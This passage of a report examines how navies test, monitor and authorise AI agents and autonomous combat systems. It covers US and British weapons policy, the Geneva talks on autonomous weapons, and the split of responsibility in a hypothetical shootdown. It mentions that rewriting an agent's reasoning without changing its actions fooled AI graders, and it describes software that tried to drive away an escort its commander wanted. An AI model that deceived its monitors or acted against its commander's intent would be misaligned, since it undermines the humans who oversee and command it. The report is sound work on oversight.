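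- **Acceptable steps.** Testers check how the agent reached an answer, including which sources and tools it used. Other AI models can help with the grading, but in one study, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false positives by up to 90%.
- **Enforced limits.** Separate software blocks forbidden actions before they happen. This suits a rule such as "no firing without approval" better than a vague aim such as "avoid escalation".
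- **Known variation.** Testers run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point to learn how much its plans normally differ. They can then recognise a real change in its behaviour.

In their review, Richard and colleagues say that agents weaken the assumption that people can supervise these systems, but they leave supervisability out when they examine which claims testers could support. Testing it would require experiments with people, and their collection did not include methods for those. They also argue that testers must measure how well an agent performs before anyone can judge whether an operator trusts it the right amount. They call supervisability the largest remaining gap. Until testers have criteria for it, promises of human oversight like those made for Agent Network will rest, in their words, on "the presence of an operator".

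The review covers public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents work instead of demonstrating them in operational tests. Navies could start testing supervision before they have a stable agent, by having crews supervise a scripted agent that makes known mistakes and measuring how many the crews catch. The results would apply to those mistakes, though a real agent might make others.

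### Monitoring after the system enters service

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find, and crews, software and opponents all change. The DoD manual therefore calls for a plan to monitor systems in service and criteria for when to test them again. It also calls for testers to support automatic alerts and ways to turn the system off or restore an earlier version. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which catches individual bad outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. A ship's crew can provide real-time oversight, while a shore office that receives records from many ships is better placed to provide systemic oversight.

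Those records should include every recommendation an operator rejects and the reason, as Richard and colleagues suggest. They point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approval becomes a habit. Suppose operators reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations in the first month and 10 of 1,000 in the sixth. To find out why, the shore office could check 200 approved recommendations from each month. If it found 2 wrong approvals in the first sample and 8 in the second, the crew would be letting more errors through, even though fewer rejections made the software look better.

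Near misses provide earlier warning than accidents because they happen more often. For the watch-team claim, a near miss could be any mistaken engagement that the crew stopped with less than 20 seconds left, or that failed only because of a launcher fault. The combat system should record these automatically. *Gettysburg*'s crew did not properly report even equipment faults, and a crew may be even less willing to report that it nearly shot down a friendly jet.

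The tests the navy needs to repeat depend on what has changed. A new identification algorithm can change which errors reach the crew, so testers should repeat the trials of the whole team. If only the display has changed, they can concentrate on how quickly people notice errors and stop the engagement. A ship that has replaced half its watch team needs new crew trials even if the software is the same.

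An agent with a memory can change its behaviour without being updated. Richard and colleagues describe one way to detect this, which is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically give it some of the inputs that the working system receives. If their answers differ, the working system's memory may have altered its behaviour. Someone still has to examine the differences, because the working system may have learned something useful and the comparison does not show which answer is better.

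The navy should also decide beforehand what would end its approval. For the watch-team claim, the conditions might include:

- the crew fails to stop a mistaken engagement, in service or in an exercise;
- the software is no longer the version that the crew tested;
- the ship's checks show that IFF is unreliable in a way the trials did not cover;
- the working system differs from its frozen copy by more than an agreed amount;
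- six months have passed since the crew's last trial.

The ship would then return to a mode that the crew has practised, such as advice only. Switching modes during an attack could cause the kind of sudden handover that Frizell and Weir warn about. If a date has expired, the switch can wait until the attack is over, but a fault that makes friendly jets look hostile may justify switching immediately.

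Retesting also requires staff, and the United States has cut the office that oversees operational tests across its armed forces. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the office's civilian posts for naval warfare fell from 15 in May 2025 to 6 in June, then rose to 8 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. According to GAO, some processes became simpler, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

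Systems that the Pentagon buys quickly may get even less independent scrutiny. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's separate office for the responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by then.

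In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reported in August that the test office had also removed all its public reports from its website. According to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, the department said this was to strengthen operational security. Withholding the reports may hide some weaknesses from opponents, but it also makes it harder for independent researchers to check whether evidence supports a claim about a crew and its software.

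## Authorising use and assigning responsibility

After the trials, officials must decide whether the evidence is good enough to send the system to sea, and a commander must decide when to switch it on. If it hits the wrong target, somebody must answer for it. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out US policy on weapons that can choose their own targets.

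### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every engagement, though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the 2023 version either.

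The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. An officer could exercise judgement by approving a single shot, or by deciding before a patrol that the ship may fire automatically at missiles within ten miles.

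The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated is autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it. A ship's combat system that fires unless someone vetoes the shot is therefore autonomous under the directive, although it has a human on the loop.

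Autonomous weapons normally need two rounds of approval from senior officials, and all three officials in each round must agree.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
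| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Trained operators can understand and switch off the system; realistic tests support its use; engineers can reprogram it quickly; someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures; lawyers have reviewed it |

A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

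Much of a warship's automated self-defence is exempt from this review. One exemption covers supervised systems that protect a crewed ship against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they are meant to engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Auto-Special, the Aegis setting for missiles close to the ship, appears to fit this description. Another covers supervised systems that protect uncrewed vessels on deployment. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and ordinary procurement approval. But the exemptions depend on how the navy intends to use the weapon, so a system designed to hit missiles stays exempt even though it could mistake a crewed jet for one.

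The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vessels or software that is not part of a weapon system. Just Security notes that it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fit. A planning tool could therefore shape which targets a commander considers without having gone through the senior review.

Little is publicly known about how often the department carries out these reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo one. In August 2023 another official said the process had started under the new version of the directive, but the details were classified. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers.

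### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could contain rules that are not public.

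US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, warning that a hurried revision could put US and allied forces at risk. He asked what would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the government has bought, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction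 to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to intervene, and the systems would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither version had become law by early December.

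Clearer rules will help only if people follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog that found Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

### British policy and international rules

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand, so British policy, like American policy, does not require a human to approve every shot. Captains in both navies could use an automatic mode against incoming missiles.

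The two governments differ mainly in how they set the boundary. Britain considers a weapon unacceptable if it lacks the required human involvement, which makes it easier to object to a weapon on principle. The American directive bans no category of autonomous weapon, but it names the officials who must approve one and lists what they must check, so it is easier to find out who approved a weapon under the American process.

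No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing law of war applies to their use. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

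The United States and China have made broader statements about human control. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

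These statements do not specify when a human must be involved. A captain who switches on an automatic mode in the morning is involved in a shot the ship fires that afternoon, and so is an officer who approves the shot itself. The Geneva negotiators will have to decide whether each kind of involvement is enough.

### Control or command

Campaigners and diplomats have often asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but the term has no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a paper with the same title as Devitt's earlier *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements common to most definitions: operators have the training and information to make good decisions; they can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening; the system is predictable and thoroughly tested; and a framework of accountability covers it from design to retirement.

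Hepworth and colleagues think this standard is poorly suited to war. An enemy can jam the link that a controller needs, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine useful. They also see a contradiction in building an autonomous machine and then stopping it from acting alone. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander delegates authority by stating an intent, and the machine acts within it much as a human subordinate would under mission command. Devitt's version relied more on people authorising specific actions in advance.

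Their paper uses ratings from an earlier analysis by Bunker to judge whether machines can meet each principle of mission command. In the table, "partly" stands for the rating "yes and no".

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot return it |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Machines can share technical information; researchers disagree about whether this extends to moral questions |
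| Commander's intent | Partly | Intent can set limits on what the machine does, but the confusion of battle makes it harder to apply |
| Mission orders | Partly | Simple tasks translate well; broad missions include tasks that nobody states |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | In complex situations, the machine is more likely to misread the aim or exceed its limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | It can calculate risks and choose an action |

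The last rating is doubtful. Software can estimate that a contact has a 2% chance of being a ferry, but the commander still has to decide whether a 2% chance of killing the passengers is acceptable for the mission. The software can then apply that decision, but it is the commander who accepts the risk.

The rating for intent is a bigger problem. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, which holds that mission command is impossible without the commander's intent. If machines can follow intent only in part, a commander can safely delegate only tasks in which the machine has little need to interpret the purpose. The convoy patrol's software, for example, kept to its written limits but still tried to drive away an escort the commander wanted.

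The standards of human command and human control also overlap. Hepworth and colleagues accept that control need not mean steering a machine remotely. Training, testing and accountability matter as much under command as under control. The standards differ mainly on whether a person must be able to intervene while the machine is acting.

### Responsibility without close control

Some critics fear that autonomous weapons will create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills someone and no person can fairly be held responsible. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead to a weapon's use, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They are right, but the existence of a chain does not show that anyone in it could have prevented a particular death. A commander can fairly be held responsible for what a machine did only if the commander could foresee roughly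 how it would behave and had the power to limit it.

Just Security's example for testing this is a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives, which also applies at sea. Suppose an aircraft detects six enemy missile boats together, and a commander sends armed uncrewed boats to attack them. The directive gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group, so a weapon that attacks only that flotilla can count as semi-autonomous.

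The uncrewed boats arrive 20 minutes later, after losing contact with the commander, and the flotilla has scattered. At 30 knots, each missile boat could be up to 10 nautical miles away in any direction. The search area is now about 314 square nautical miles, and fishing boats are working in it. If an uncrewed boat sinks a trawler there, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected the target.

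If the order said only "destroy the missile boats", the commander should answer for leaving the choice of target so open, but they could not have predicted which vessel the software would attack. A better order would allow an attack only while at least four of the six boats were within two miles of one another, and only for 30 minutes. Otherwise, the uncrewed boats would hold fire and report. These limits would follow the directive's rule on time and area.

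A commander who gives the second order has made the important choice, even though nobody can intervene later. Command without close control can therefore leave people with enough responsibility if the limits are narrow enough for the commander to predict what the machine will do, but not if the machine has to interpret a broad purpose to decide whom to kill. The same condition would apply to Synthesized Command and Control, since a commander would need to understand how its weights change a weapon's behaviour.

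### Duties at each stage

The directive assigns many duties to particular offices. The military departments, for example, must certify that operators have the right training, and regional commanders must use a system in ways that match its testing and approval. The table adapts these duties to a ship's combat system. It also lists what each person must tell others, because a commander cannot take account of a weakness that the designers or testers did not disclose.

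| Who | Main duty | Must pass on | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Build clear displays, enforceable limits and a stop control that works | Assumptions and known weaknesses | Faults that careful design would have avoided |
| Tester | Test the crew and equipment together in realistic conditions | Conditions the trials did not cover | Claims that the evidence did not support |
| Approving authority | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for named missions; monitor the system in service | Limits on its use and faults reported by other ships | The risk it accepted and any warning it failed to share |
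| Commander | Decide when to use the system, with what limits and for how long | Intent, limits and who may stop it | Using the system outside its approval, for longer than necessary or despite known faults |
| Operator | Watch the system, question its output and stop it when necessary | Faults and disagreements | What they did with the time and information they had |

The approving authority needs to be a named person or office with the power to withdraw approval. An assurance case can inform the decision, but a person still has to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. For exempt self-defence systems, the navy has to name this authority itself, because the three senior officials may never review them.

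### A failure in which everyone followed procedure

Suppose a destroyer is patrolling near a coast after a warning of missile attacks. The captain has switched on an automatic mode that fires at missiles within 10 miles. It may not fire at anything close to the reported position of a friendly aircraft. If the position reports are more than 15 seconds old, the software must request approval before firing.

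The ship's data link drops out and reconnects. About once in every 300 reconnections, a hidden fault puts a new time on old position reports. This time it happens as a friendly jet returns low and fast. The operator's display shows a healthy link and fresh data, but the software places the jet six miles from its true position. It wrongly identifies the jet as a missile and fires four seconds later, killing the pilot.

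The designers had met the written requirement to reject old reports. The testers had run 60 trials with one reconnection in each and seen no fault. A fault that occurs in 1 of 300 reconnections has a (299/300)⁶⁰, or about 82%, chance of not appearing in 60 trials. The approving authority had accepted the test results and correctly treated the system as exempt from senior review. The captain had used the mode for its approved purpose during a real warning, and the operator had been watching the display.

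Nobody aboard could reasonably have found the fault, but somebody ashore might have. If 40 ships each reconnect 10 times a day, the fault will appear about 400 ÷ 300 = 1.3 times a day across the fleet. Most cases do no harm because no friendly aircraft is in danger. Each still leaves a trace, since an aircraft seems to jump several miles when the next correct report arrives. An office that compared records from many ships could have noticed these jumps within weeks.

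The approving authority therefore bears the most responsibility, because monitoring the system in service was its job. If it followed a procedure that did not include comparing records, it has to explain why the procedure was inadequate. The designers have to explain why the software accepted the time on each report without checking it against radar, and then correct the fault. The testers should state how rare a fault their 60 trials could have missed. The captain has to report the shootdown, preserve the records and stop using the mode until the cause is known, unless another attack leaves no safer choice.

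None of these people necessarily deserves punishment, but that would change if the facts were slightly different. If another ship had reported a jumping aircraft a month earlier and the approving authority had not warned the fleet, the authority would be at fault. If the captain had left the automatic mode on for six hours after the missile warning ended, the captain would share the blame, because the ship would have been endangering friendly aircraft for no good reason. If the operator had noticed a jump and kept quiet, the inquiry should ask why, including whether the crew had learned that nobody acted on such reports.

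### How much the captain should answer for

Navies traditionally hold a captain responsible for everything that happens aboard. This gives one person a clear duty to learn what the ship's automation can do, insist on repairs and train the crew for its failures. A designer ashore cannot switch off a dangerous mode during a patrol. If everyone in the table shared responsibility equally, each person could expect somebody else to deal with a problem. An operator with doubts also needs to know who can settle them.

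A captain cannot inspect the software's code or run thousands of trials. Punishing a captain for a fault that nobody aboard could see would not help the next captain see it. It might encourage captains to hide near misses, or to avoid an automatic mode even when it is the crew's best protection. It could also let the people who designed and approved the system escape scrutiny.

The directive gives a reason to spread the blame more widely. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Officials who approve a weapon on these terms have accepted that it may sometimes hit the wrong target, so they cannot fairly treat every such mistake as the captain's personal failing.

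The captain can keep full responsibility for running the ship without taking all the blame for a failure. After a shootdown, the captain should have to explain every decision made aboard, but punishment should depend on what the captain knew, should have found out and could have done. In the hypothetical case, the destroyer's captain would probably pass even the stricter test that investigators applied to *Gettysburg*'s captain, because no information available aboard revealed the fault. An inquiry would still need the power to question the designers, testers and approving authority, or it could learn only that the crew had done nothing wrong.
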